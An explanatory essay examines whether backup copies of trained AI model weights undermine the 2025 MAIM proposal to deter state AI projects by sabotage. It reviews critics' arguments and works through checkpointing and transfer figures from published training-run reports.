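# Backup Copies of AI Model Weights and the Limits of Stopping a Rival by Sabotage

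## Why copies of a trained model could end the threat of sabotage

A large AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, is stored as a set of computer files made up almost entirely of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one part of a calculation feeds into the next. Anyone who has the full set of weights, along with the right software and chips, can run the model.

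A model's weights are set by training, in which a computer program feeds text or other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Large developers repeat this step on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Because chips can fail and programs can crash, the program regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the run's state from which engineers can resume training. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, meaning the chips and the processing they supply.

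Training a model costs far more than running it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of inference, or running a trained model, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words). At that rate, GPT-4's training budget would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These prices are old, but the argument about copies depends on the gap between them and very little on the exact figures.

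Some strategists expect a state with a large enough lead in AI to dominate its rivals militarily, which would give the rivals a reason to stop it. That expectation is the basis for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal under which states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Sabotage is a promising threat against something that is expensive to build and easy to destroy. A trained model is expensive to build, but it is much less clear that anyone could destroy it once its owner has stored copies in enough places.

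### Denial and punishment

Rushby (2025), in *An introduction to deterrence by denial*, traces the two standard kinds of deterrence to the strategist Glenn Snyder, who distinguished them in 1960. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty that follows even if the act succeeds, while deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, so there is little reason to try it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example of each: arming an ally so that it can repel an invasion is denial, and threatening an invader with economic sanctions is punishment. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND study of how states prevent aggression, points out that most real policies combine the two.

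In the AI case, denial means persuading a rival that saboteurs will wreck its model before it becomes useful. Punishment means persuading the rival that the model will bring it more harm than benefit, because its power grid, trade or cities will suffer in retaliation. Backup copies affect denial but not punishment, since a government with a thousand copies of its best model can still lose its export markets.

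That limit matters because a threat of punishment is not a full substitute for a threat of denial. Rushby reports that the deterrence scholars Michael Mazarr and Lawrence Freedman both regard denial as more reliable. Freedman argues that a state controls the outcome when it carries out a threat of denial, whereas after punishing an opponent it is still trying to coerce one who may hold out. The history behind this preference is mostly about armies. Freedman's *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* recounts that people first took deterrence to mean the threat of severe punishment, because they associated it with nuclear weapons, and that denial later came to mean conventional forces able to stop an invasion of Western Europe. If copies make denial impossible, a would-be saboteur loses the more reliable threat and keeps the one more likely to lead to war. So even if copies end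 the threat of sabotage as a way to keep a model from a rival, they may not make anyone safer.

The owner of a model can also use denial, deterring a saboteur by making sabotage likely to fail. Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can hardly make a credible threat of an attack it doubts would succeed. A well-placed backup is one of the cheapest ways to create that doubt, since it requires only another disk in a different location rather than missile defences or hardened bunkers.

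### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the case for copies runs as follows.

1. Training is the costly step in obtaining a powerful model.
2. The product of training is a file.
3. Files copy cheaply.
4. An attacker who wants to deprive the owner of the model must therefore destroy every copy.
5. So a state that wants to deny a rival the model must act before training begins or while it is still going on.

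The denial window is the period in which an attack could still keep a rival from obtaining a given trained model. If the argument is sound, this window closes soon after training ends, as quickly as the owner can distribute copies of the files.

The claim that training is the costly step has good support. RAND describes the weights as the combined result of all the hard prerequisites: compute (it cites an estimate of thousands of GPU-years for GPT-4, a GPU being the type of chip used for most AI work), training data, and improvements in method. An owner who lost every copy would have to assemble all of these again, but one with a surviving copy needs only enough compute for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture, the layout of the calculation that the weights fill in. RAND lists these two requirements for a thief, and the same reasoning applies to an owner who still has the weights.

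A model's owner can also copy its weights quickly and cheaply. RAND puts the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, in the range of terabytes and expects them to grow. A terabyte fits on a single consumer hard disk, and a network link of ten gigabits per second carries it in under fourteen minutes. RAND thinks the size of the weights helps defenders, because an unauthorised transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than a small one. For the owner, the size is a minor nuisance. The main drawback of another copy is that it gives a thief another place to steal the weights from.

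Companies make many copies of a model's weights for ordinary commercial reasons. Every group of servers that answers customers has to hold the weights, so a model in wide commercial use already exists at every site that serves it. An unreleased model may exist in only one or two places, and the most recently trained model, presumably the one a rival worries about most, is the most likely to have so few copies. The argument that copies protect a model from sabotage is therefore weakest in the first hours or days after training ends. A cautious developer can shorten that period by arranging the backups beforehand.

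Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, limit what an attacker can achieve by striking before training ends. MIRI argues that interfering with a training run at best sets the developer back, since engineers can restart the run or return to the last good state before the sabotage, even if they don't notice the damage at once. If the developer had stored checkpoints at another site, an attack that destroyed the entire training cluster three-quarters of the way through would leave it with a three-quarters-trained model and nowhere to finish it. The loss would be serious, but more of chips and time than of the model. The window for denying a rival the model may therefore begin to narrow well before the run is over.

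### How many copies are enough

The conclusion follows only if destroying every copy is out of reach in practice. The simplest way to test that is to suppose that the owner keeps *n* copies, that the attacker goes after all of them, and that each attack succeeds with the same probability *q*, independently of the others. The attacker destroys everything only if every attack succeeds, which happens with probability *q* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one copy survives is therefore

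P(at least one survives) = 1 − *q*ⁿ

Suppose a very capable attacker destroys any given copy nine times out of ten, so that *q* = 0.9. A single copy then has a 10% chance of surviving. With ten copies, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and with 44 it is about 99%. Against a weaker attacker with *q* = 0.5, seven copies are enough for 99%. Against a nearly perfect one with *q* = 0.99, the owner needs 459, which is still manageable because each copy takes up only a disk or two.

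The formula also gives the success rate an attacker needs against each copy. Suppose a government will order a strike only if it has a 90% chance of eliminating the model altogether. It must then have about a 99% chance of destroying each copy if there are ten, and about a 99.8% chance if there are forty-four. Few military or cyber operations are that reliable. The demand for near-certainty is realistic. MIRI notes that a strategy of denial may be ineffective unless it can almost guarantee that the unwanted act fails, and a rival that believes world power is at stake will accept fairly poor odds of keeping its model.

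The formula assumes that copies fail independently, and that assumption is questionable. One fire could destroy ten copies in the same building, and one intruder could delete ten copies protected by the same administrator password. Engineers call a single event that destroys several copies a common-cause failure, and the formula leaves such events out. Its *n* should be the number of copies that fail separately, which can be far smaller than the number of files.

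The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows where every copy is. If the attacker doesn't know about one copy, it can't target that copy, so it will fail to destroy them all however effective it is against the rest. The exception is an attack that reaches the unknown copy by luck, as self-spreading malware might. Without such luck, an attacker that thinks there is a 30% chance its rival has hidden a copy should expect at most a 70% chance of complete success, even with perfect weapons. Only better intelligence, not more firepower, can raise that limit.

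A single well-hidden offline copy, with no network connection to the systems it backs up, may be more useful than a dozen copies the attacker knows about. Rushby quotes Mazarr's definition of denial, which centers on depriving an aggressor of "confidence in attaining its objectives". The mere plausibility of a hidden copy could remove much of that confidence, even if the owner never made one. But an owner who is bluffing has nothing to restore if the attacker strikes anyway.

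### Weights, compute and know-how

The argument so far covers only an attacker who wants to erase the weights. An attacker could also target at least two other things, and copying the weights does not directly protect either of them.

Compute is more exposed to sabotage than weights are, because chips have to be manufactured rather than copied. The owner of a ruined data centre can restore it only after finding new chips, buildings and electricity. A single answer is very cheap at half a cent per thousand tokens, but a state that wants thousands of instances of a model working at once on weapons design or code-breaking needs a great many chips for inference alone. It also needs chips to train the model's successor. If its weights survive but its data centres don't, the owner can use the model only as much as its remaining compute allows. Wildeford and Delaney reply, correctly, that a state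 can rebuild destroyed data centres and move training to other facilities, but their reply leaves open how long that takes.

Know-how covers the architecture, the training code, the choice and preparation of data, and the experience of people who have trained models before. Some of this is in files, which an owner can back up along with the weights. The rest is in people's heads, which makes it hard to copy deliberately but also hard to destroy. RAND notes that a model's architecture is simple enough for an engineer to memorise and take out of the building, and that many staff need to know it. RAND is concerned with theft, but the same facts mean that bombing a data centre does not erase a country's knowledge of how to train models.

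The argument for copies therefore applies only to a particular trained model. If an attacker would settle for slowing its rival's whole programme, or for limiting how widely the rival can use the models it already has, it can get much of what it wants without destroying any backups.

A rival can also damage the weights without deleting them. Banerjee, in a post for the compute policy team of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, uses the term "model sabotage" for poisoning a model so that it becomes less intelligent or less efficient. His precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked Iranian centrifuges by subtly changing how they ran while reporting normal operation. If the corruption happens during training, every later backup will contain it, so making more of them doesn't help. This weakens the claim that an attacker must destroy every copy, though probably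 only modestly. Banerjee thinks such degradation is somewhat easier to detect than subtler tampering, because developers monitor performance and run benchmarks. A developer that has kept its older checkpoints can then go back to a clean one.

How far the argument holds in practice depends on several facts outside the formula: how much work an attack in mid-training would destroy, given how often developers save checkpoints; how often backups that looked separate have turned out to share a weakness; and whether anybody can recall weights once they have spread beyond their owner's control. It also depends on what a state could still do with its weights after losing most of its chips. Each additional copy adds some risk of theft, and at some number of copies that risk may outweigh the protection. Nuclear strategy offers two comparisons. Missile submarines also depend on the enemy not knowing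 where they are, and governments have attacked nuclear programmes because they believed they would soon be too late. If a rival's denial window does close when training ends, a government that takes the threat seriously may feel the same pressure to attack early.

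## The 2025 proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage, and its critics

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March of that year. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models. *Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state with sole control of such a system could dominate its rivals, and that a state that built one and lost control of it would endanger everybody. Rivals would have a reason to intervene in either case, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect any bid for sole possession to provoke preventive sabotage. They named the resulting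 standoff after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike.

MAIM is a forecast that states can cripple each other's AI projects and will do so if frightened enough. It is also a recommendation that they preserve this mutual vulnerability and make it safer with warnings, talks and inspections. Backup copies affect the forecast first, because a state that can protect its best model with a few disks is less vulnerable than the forecast assumes.

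### The ladder of attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder. A state starts with espionage, to learn how far its rival has got, and moves on to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. If that fails, it can turn to overt cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally broader hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on the proposal, says that escalating in stages gives the rival a chance to back down at each step and lets the attacker, which can't be sure what the milder measures will achieve, find out whether it needs the harsher ones.

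Backups help only against the steps between espionage and broader hostilities, and even there they restore files and not chips.

The proposal also depends on the claim that no state could shield its project in time. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), a reply to critics, argues that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies also have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all of these weaknesses would need a lot of time and effort, and would fall behind its competitors.

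These reasons concern chips, buildings, supply chains and secrecy, and none of them shows that an attacker could destroy a finished model. Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss backups in their reply. The original paper treats copied weights as a proliferation danger, because once a developer has released a model's weights to the public, nobody can take them back, and rogue actors can use them. The ease of copying would also make it harder for a government to erase a rival's model, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not appear to draw that conclusion.

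### A red line that comes after the model

A deterrent threat needs a red line, an act that triggers the response. Hendrycks's example, in a post on X that MIRI quotes, was a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He and his co-authors call this an intelligence recursion, because the AIs would design better AIs, which would then take over the designing. Hendrycks wrote that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from the current practice of using AI to assist human researchers, and single it out because it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

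A state that crosses this line must already have a model that can do AI research without human help. It will have saved the weights and loaded them onto enough servers to run thousands of instances at once. So the denial window for that model has probably closed before the rival has grounds to attack.

An attack at this stage has to target the running fleet's chips, electricity, cooling or network connections. It can't take the automated researcher away from its owner, but it can delay the more powerful successors that the researcher would design. Those don't exist yet, so nobody has a backup of them. Defenders of MAIM can therefore answer the argument about copies by pointing out that the system they most want to prevent would come after the one already backed up.

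The answer has a limit, because an attack on a fleet delays the work only for as long as the fleet stays down. Suppose a recursion needs six months of work from the whole fleet. To delay it by six months, an attacker must stop the fleet for six months or hold it to half speed for a year. If the owner has saved the fleet's code, results and intermediate models along with the weights, the owner can then resume where the work stopped. To prevent the successor from ever being built, the attacker would have to strike again whenever the owner rebuilt the fleet.

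MIRI doubts that the rival would get even one good opportunity for sabotage. Some people find it plausible that a recursion would go too fast for another state to detect and respond to, and Abecassis argues that a line drawn at the deployment of automated researchers leaves almost no margin for error. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. A fast recursion might also produce several generations of safely stored models while a foreign government was still debating the first, because the owner can copy each model as soon as it has been trained.

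The recursion may also have no clear starting point. Wildeford and Delaney, like MIRI, raise the problem of "salami slicing", in which a developer hands research over to its AIs a little at a time and never takes a step large enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival seems interested in testing exactly where that threshold lies.

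That example fits deterrence by punishment better than deterrence by denial. A government can wait a week to retaliate for an attack on its power grid and still impose the full penalty. But if a saboteur takes an extra week to decide whether its rival has crossed the line, the model it hoped to prevent may already be on disks in several cities.

### Why the critics expect delay

MIRI expects sabotage of a training run to delay a project but not stop it, because developers can go back to a clean checkpoint. Abecassis expects much the same of attacks on hardware. Malware that destroys chips would have to spread across machines of different makes under different operators, and defenders could stop it just by turning off the power. It would also be hard to reach enough of the hardware with missiles and drones, and a government might hesitate to order such overt attacks.

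His evidence on malware is Stuxnet. He writes that even its successful attack on Iran probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If an attack disabled 11% of an AI fleet's chips and research slowed in proportion, six months of work would take about three weeks longer.

One case isn't enough to predict how well such an attack would work against a data centre. Stuxnet's designers wanted it to stay hidden, which limited how much it could break at once, but a saboteur in a hurry could accept discovery. An attacker also doesn't need to reach every chip if it can cut their shared power or cooling. The 11% figure is evidence that a sophisticated attack can fall far short of full coverage, but it is a weaker basis for forecasting the damage to AI hardware.

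Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act out a race between states. The American and Chinese sides have often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and both have kept advancing, but more slowly. He has yet to see espionage, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halt AI development in a game. He calls this a limited sample, and the outcomes also depend on what the games' designers assumed about sabotage.

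Wildeford and Delaney add that AI work is becoming less tied to particular buildings as developers learn to spread training and computing over many sites. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary from the same month as the original proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also doubted that the threat was credible. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their point that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

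Defenders of MAIM would question whether an attacker needs to hit hundreds of sites. Hendrycks and Khoja stress how much frontier development depends on very large data centres, and an attacker might need to destroy only a few of those to stop a particular fleet. But surviving weights help their owner most in this case, because a state that still has the file can load it into any other data centre with suitable chips, including ones that normally serve commercial customers. The attacker's list of targets therefore grows from the few sites that house the fleet towards the hundreds that Mazarr has in mind.

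Hendrycks and Khoja's broader answer is that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They hope it will forestall destabilising projects for some years, until states can adopt a more reliably verifiable form of deterrence. This is a reasonable aim, and backups don't defeat it as long as chips stay scarce. But delay is a more modest aim than denial, and it is unclear whether the threat of it would deter anyone.

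### Whether a threat of delay deters

Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of a maiming attack might not deter a state from continuing its AI project. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a state that stops its own project loses the programme, essentially the same loss it would suffer in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

A simple calculation shows what this argument depends on. Let *V* be the value a state places on finishing its project, *s* the chance that sabotage stops the project for good, and *L* whatever else the state loses in a successful attack. If stopping voluntarily counts as zero, continuing is worth (1 − *s*)*V* − *sL* on average. The state does better to stop only if

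*s* > *V* / (*V* + *L*)

Rehman and colleagues in effect set *L* to zero, which means that only certain success will deter. That goes a little too far, because an attack may destroy billions of dollars' worth of hardware that a state would keep if it stopped voluntarily. But if leaders value success ten times as highly as they fear such losses, the attacker still needs a better than 91% chance of stopping the project permanently to deter them. Backups make that hard to achieve because they turn most successful attacks into delays.

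Leaders may not decide by the average outcome. Abecassis allows that a cautious government might give up a project it was very likely to lose, even if the average outcome favoured continuing, but he also thinks that fear of a rival could push leaders to continue. On balance, he expects the threat of delay alone to be too weak to deter a state that believes world dominance is at stake. The attacker would then have to raise *L* by threatening broader punishment, which carries a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

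Hendrycks and Khoja consider a rival that wants superintelligence at any cost, though they doubt that a real state would behave this way. They argue that the threat of sabotage would still influence it. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it protected its project and refused to negotiate, that would confirm its intentions to other states, which "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". They don't say what those steps would be. If ordinary sabotage had already failed, the remaining options would probably be near the top of the ladder, and using them would be the shift towards punishment that Abecassis warned about.

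Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*, which opposes a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They see some promise in carefully designed deterrence, but warn that if projects become resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, MAIM will depend on missile strikes alone and become unstable. Backups make this more likely because they protect files well against covert attacks but leave large buildings as exposed to missiles as before.

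Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. A state that moves a huge data centre underground can hardly hide the construction, so rivals could object or make a treaty against it. But careful companies make backups anyway, and a disk is easy to conceal. Hendrycks and Khoja mention verification through checks on location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. These might reveal what a rival's chips are doing but could hardly prove that no spare copy of a model exists. States could perhaps agree to keep their compute vulnerable, but they would have little reason to trust a similar promise about weights.

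### Stealing the model instead of destroying it

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the weaker side could also protect itself by stealing the model. They judge that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment under their article that theft is "arguably a type of maiming attack", since it narrows the capability gap between the two states. On this view, the danger to a rival comes from the size of the gap, which the rival can reduce by slowing the leader down or by catching up.

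If theft counts as maiming, extra copies can make an attack easier, because a thief needs only one. But this stretches the term, because the owner's project keeps working. Stealing a model might reassure a government that fears domination, but not one that fears the AI will escape human control, since two states would then be running the dangerous system.

The thief also needs enough chips to use what it has stolen. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a late-2025 review of the debate, Delaney notes that a shortage of compute could keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. He adds that if theft did work until late in the race, there might never be a large lead, and so no reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals'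 projects or stealing their best models. Well-guarded backups could therefore make war more likely by taking away the milder options of disruption and theft.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney also tried to quantify the forecast. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, and he breaks the argument into three claims. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that China will carry out maiming attacks if it expects this, and a 60% chance that the United States, if attacked, will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

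Delaney describes the result as the chance that these pressures will slow AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly much longer. This is different from the chance that sabotage would keep a model from its owner, because development could be delayed that long even if every copy of every model survived.

His definitions also make it somewhat unclear what the 25% covers. He counts the second claim as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. Read literally, the first two claims together give a 42% chance of such a delay, and the third adds that the United States retreats. He treats the claims as largely independent, but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. The figures are his own judgements, and he offers no model or data to support them.

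Judging by the attacks he lists, a longer delay might require nuclear weapons. The list runs from cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage of data centres, through frequent assassinations of leading researchers and conventional missile strikes, to nuclear attack. The one he says would cause a setback of years is a small number of nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics across the continental United States. He thinks China is much less likely to use the attacks at the nuclear end of the list.

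Delaney mentions a cheaper option that backups don't fully protect against. China might hide malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim that it had. The United States could then have many intact copies of a model that it didn't trust with military work. A clean earlier checkpoint would help only if the developer could tell when the tampering began, and if China's claim were false, there would be no tampering to find.

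### Protect the projects, or draw the line earlier

Researchers at RAND have since argued for making AI projects harder to disrupt. In his later essay, from early 2026, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure and add more redundancy. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to escape retaliation by striking first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War and recommend a more resilient AI ecosystem and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

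For Mazarr, then, a well-protected copy would help keep the peace by giving a rival less to gain from attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secret and heavily protected race would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. Much of the disagreement depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so no single advance would give one side absolute superiority. If he is right, no particular set of weights is worth a war, but if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion, a rival that can't disrupt a protected project may conclude that it is about to lose everything, and backups would add to its alarm.

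MIRI's alternative is to draw the red line before any dangerous model exists. Abecassis suggests placing it at the manufacture of advanced chips, or at the concentration of compute in data centres that frontier development requires. Other states could monitor both more easily than a model's abilities, and there would be no trained model to back up. He acknowledges that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. It would also require governments to threaten factories and data centres while the danger was still only predicted. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that better transparency could support earlier red lines with wider margins of safety.

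## A published training run: what an attack in mid-training would destroy

The critics of MAIM expect sabotage in mid-training to delay a developer but not destroy its model. The length of the delay depends on how often the developer saves its work and how far from the chips it keeps the copies. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, sometimes publish enough engineering detail to work out the delay.

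*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) is the technical report on Ling 2.0, a family of open-weight models from the Ling Team at Inclusion AI, a Chinese developer. The largest, Ling-1T, has a trillion parameters, or weights. It uses only 51 billion of them on any one token, but a checkpoint has to store all trillion. In pre-training, the long first phase, the model learned to predict text from 20 trillion tokens. It then trained on another 750 billion tokens, with more long documents and worked reasoning. The team ran Ling-1T on 2,016 Nvidia Hopper GPUs for its baseline speed measurements.

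The team saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes. Each save originally took 269 seconds, largely because one GPU had to regenerate and check a description of how the files fit together. That description depends only on the model's architecture, so the engineers stored it once and reused it. This cut the save to 30 seconds, and the share of training time spent on saving fell from 2.43% to 0.82%. If those shares are the save time divided by the gap between saves, the team went from saving about every three hours to about once an hour.

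### Why developers save so often

A 48-minute interval makes sense even without the threat of attack, because large training runs often break down on their own. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on an earlier generation of models, covers the training of a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,000 GPUs. In 54 days the job stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned only 47 of those stops, for tasks such as firmware upgrades. About 78% of the other 419 came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and a single failed GPU could force the entire job to restart.

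Even so, Meta's engineers had to do major manual work only three times, and the cluster spent more than 90% of the period on useful training. So even if the stops caused all the lost time, each set training back by at most about 17 minutes on average.

A developer that saves too often wastes time on saving, and one that saves too rarely has to repeat a lot of work after each failure. A standard calculation balances the two. Let δ be the time a save takes, *T* the interval between saves, and *M* the average time between failures. Saving uses up a fraction δ/*T* of the run. A failure lands on average halfway between two saves, so repeated work uses up about *T*/2*M*. The total is smallest when

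*T* = √(2δ*M*)

Meta's unexpected failures occurred about every 3.1 hours, on roughly eight times as many GPUs as in Ling-1T's baseline. If Ling-1T's chips failed at the same rate as Meta's, the baseline cluster would fail about once every 25 hours. The best interval between saves would then be 39 minutes with 30-second saves, close to the team's 48, and nearly two hours with the old 269-second saves. So an engineer who speeds up saving purely to keep expensive chips busy also reduces how much work a saboteur can destroy.

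Some developers save much more often than this. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes a cluster built by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives a typical interval of five minutes, with each save taking a few seconds.

### How long a copy takes to leave the building

A checkpoint stored next to the cluster protects against a broken GPU but not against the loss of the site. Protecting against that requires a copy at another site, and the transfer time depends on the checkpoint's size.

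Finished weights are the smallest useful package. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on another open-weight family, lists 758 GB of final weights for a model with 375 billion parameters, or about two bytes per parameter. Developers also release versions that store each weight in eight bits, or one byte.

To resume training exactly where it stopped, engineers also need the optimizer state, which is mainly running averages used to decide how far to move each weight. Ling-1T's optimizer, AdamW, keeps two of these averages per weight. In a common arrangement, a checkpoint stores 14 bytes per weight: two for the working copy, four for a more precise copy, and four for each average. We assume this arrangement for Ling-1T; the figure is not a published one. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which covers widely used training software, includes optimizers that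 store each average in two bytes, which would reduce the total to about 10.

For a model of a trillion parameters, on a link of 10 gigabits per second that carries nothing else, the times are:

| What the owner copies | Bytes per parameter | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in eight bits | 1 | 1 TB | 13 minutes |
| Weights in sixteen bits | 2 | 2 TB | 27 minutes |
| Training state with smaller averages | 10 | 10 TB | 2 hours 13 minutes |
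| Full training state | 14 | 14 TB | 3 hours 7 minutes |

Judging by Meta's figures, 14 bytes per parameter is at least a reasonable guess. A full checkpoint of the 405-billion-parameter model would then be about 5.7 TB, or some 350 MB per GPU, which is within the range of 1 MB to 4 GB per GPU that Meta reports saving. The run's storage system could write 2 TB per second for sustained periods, so a checkpoint of that size would take about three seconds to save. It had 240 petabytes (240,000 TB) of space on 7,500 servers, enough for more than 40,000 such checkpoints.

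The table uses a deliberately slow link of 10 gigabits per second. Connections between GPUs inside Meta's cluster ran at 400 gigabits per second, which would carry 14 TB in under five minutes, though a developer would have to pay for that sort of capacity between two cities. On the slower link, each of Ling-1T's checkpoints takes more than three hours to transfer, and a new one appears every 48 minutes. A developer could therefore send only every fourth checkpoint, or one every 3 hours and 12 minutes. Sending all of them would require about 39 gigabits per second.

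The developer could send only the weights after every save. If the optimizer state were lost, engineers could probably restart cautiously from the weights and let the optimizer's running averages build up again, because Ling-1T's settings make those averages depend mostly on the last 10 to 20 steps, in a run of well over 200,000. They would also lose the more precise copy of each weight, which might make the restart less smooth.

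### What the attacker gets

Suppose that a run like Ling-1T's takes 100 days and that an attacker strikes on day 60.

If the attack cuts the power or the cooling but leaves the disks intact, the owner loses at most 48 minutes of work, or one part in 3,000 of the whole run. To resume, the owner has to wait until the site is running again or take the files elsewhere.

If the attack destroys the building and everything in it, the loss depends on the copies at other sites. When every fourth checkpoint is sent over the slow link, the newest complete copy is at its oldest just before a transfer finishes, at about 6 hours and 20 minutes. That is less than 0.3% of the run. The owner has to replace its chips but keeps almost all of its training progress. Without a copy at another site, it would lose 60 days of training.

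The checkpoint intervals that developers publish can understate how much training an attack would destroy, because the newest copies are often stored where the same attack could destroy them. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes a system that spreads checkpoints over three levels: the machine's own memory, the memory of other machines, and remote long-term storage. Memory is fast, so engineers can save to it often and recover from it quickly. But "remote" can just mean another machine on the network. If two neighbouring servers hold copies in memory, one copy survives when a single server fails, but a fire could destroy both.

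The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes backup servers that take over from failed ones, and an alert that goes off if the run completes no training step within three minutes. These measures protect well against the failures that Meta counted, but they also wouldn't help an owner that had lost the whole site.

Once the owner has suitable chips, restarting is quick. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a training run on 504 GPUs, in which the machines took about 25 minutes at the start of a session to load the checkpoint and training data into memory. The owner also needs the training data and code at the new site. K2-Horizon's developers published 21.6 TB of training data, which would cross the slow link in under five hours, and an owner has to transfer most of it only once. So nearly all of the delay after an attack would come from the search for replacement chips.

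### A window that closes in steps

A training run produces a long series of models, each with its own denial window. Once the checkpoint from the 5-trillion-token mark has reached another site, an attacker can no longer deny the owner a model with 5 trillion tokens of training. The 10-trillion-token model is still exposed until its own checkpoint arrives. In the 100-day example, a copy leaves every 3 hours and 12 minutes, so the owner secures a slightly better model about 750 times before the run ends.

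A half-trained model is usually worse than the amount of training it has had would suggest. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Most developers reduce it towards the end of a run, and the model improves noticeably as they do. A checkpoint from the middle of the run lacks this improvement, so an attacker might hope to leave the owner with a nearly useless model.

The Ling Team's method weakens that hope. The team held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up and then averaged the weights of several saved checkpoints. It shows mathematically that, under simplifying assumptions, averaging has the same effect as lowering the rate, and in its tests averaging did better by one to two points. The final Ling 2.0 base model is an average of 32 checkpoints. The method doesn't require choosing the end of the run in advance, so an owner whose cluster burned down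 at 15 trillion tokens could probably average its last few checkpoints and get a decent model without more training. It would need several of them stored off site, but 32 sets of weights at two bytes per parameter take up only 64 TB.

Progress is also uneven. In the last 600 billion tokens, the team added chain-of-thought data, which shows problems worked through step by step. On MATH, a test of competition problems, the Ling-1T base model scored 82.8% with this data and 67.4% without it, although the data made little difference on some other tests. An attack just before this stage would delay a large gain in mathematics, but perhaps not for long, because the owner would already have finished the part of training that needs the most chips. The remaining stage accounts for less than 3% of the tokens, or about three days of the 100, so a replacement cluster a tenth of the size could complete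 it in about a month.

### No clear finishing date

Training now continues after pre-training. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes how the Ling Team built a second model, Ring-1T, from the same base. The team first trained it on long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. One stage rewarded correct answers in fields such as mathematics and coding, and another rewarded responses that people preferred.

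Ring-1T scored 93.4% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Ling-1T, which the team trained to answer without long reasoning, scored 70.4%. A government that wanted to deny its rival "the model" would have had to decide whether that meant Ling-1T, Ring-1T or the base model they share. If it had waited for proof that the base model could become as strong as Ring-1T, the team would already have saved the base model's weights to a file.

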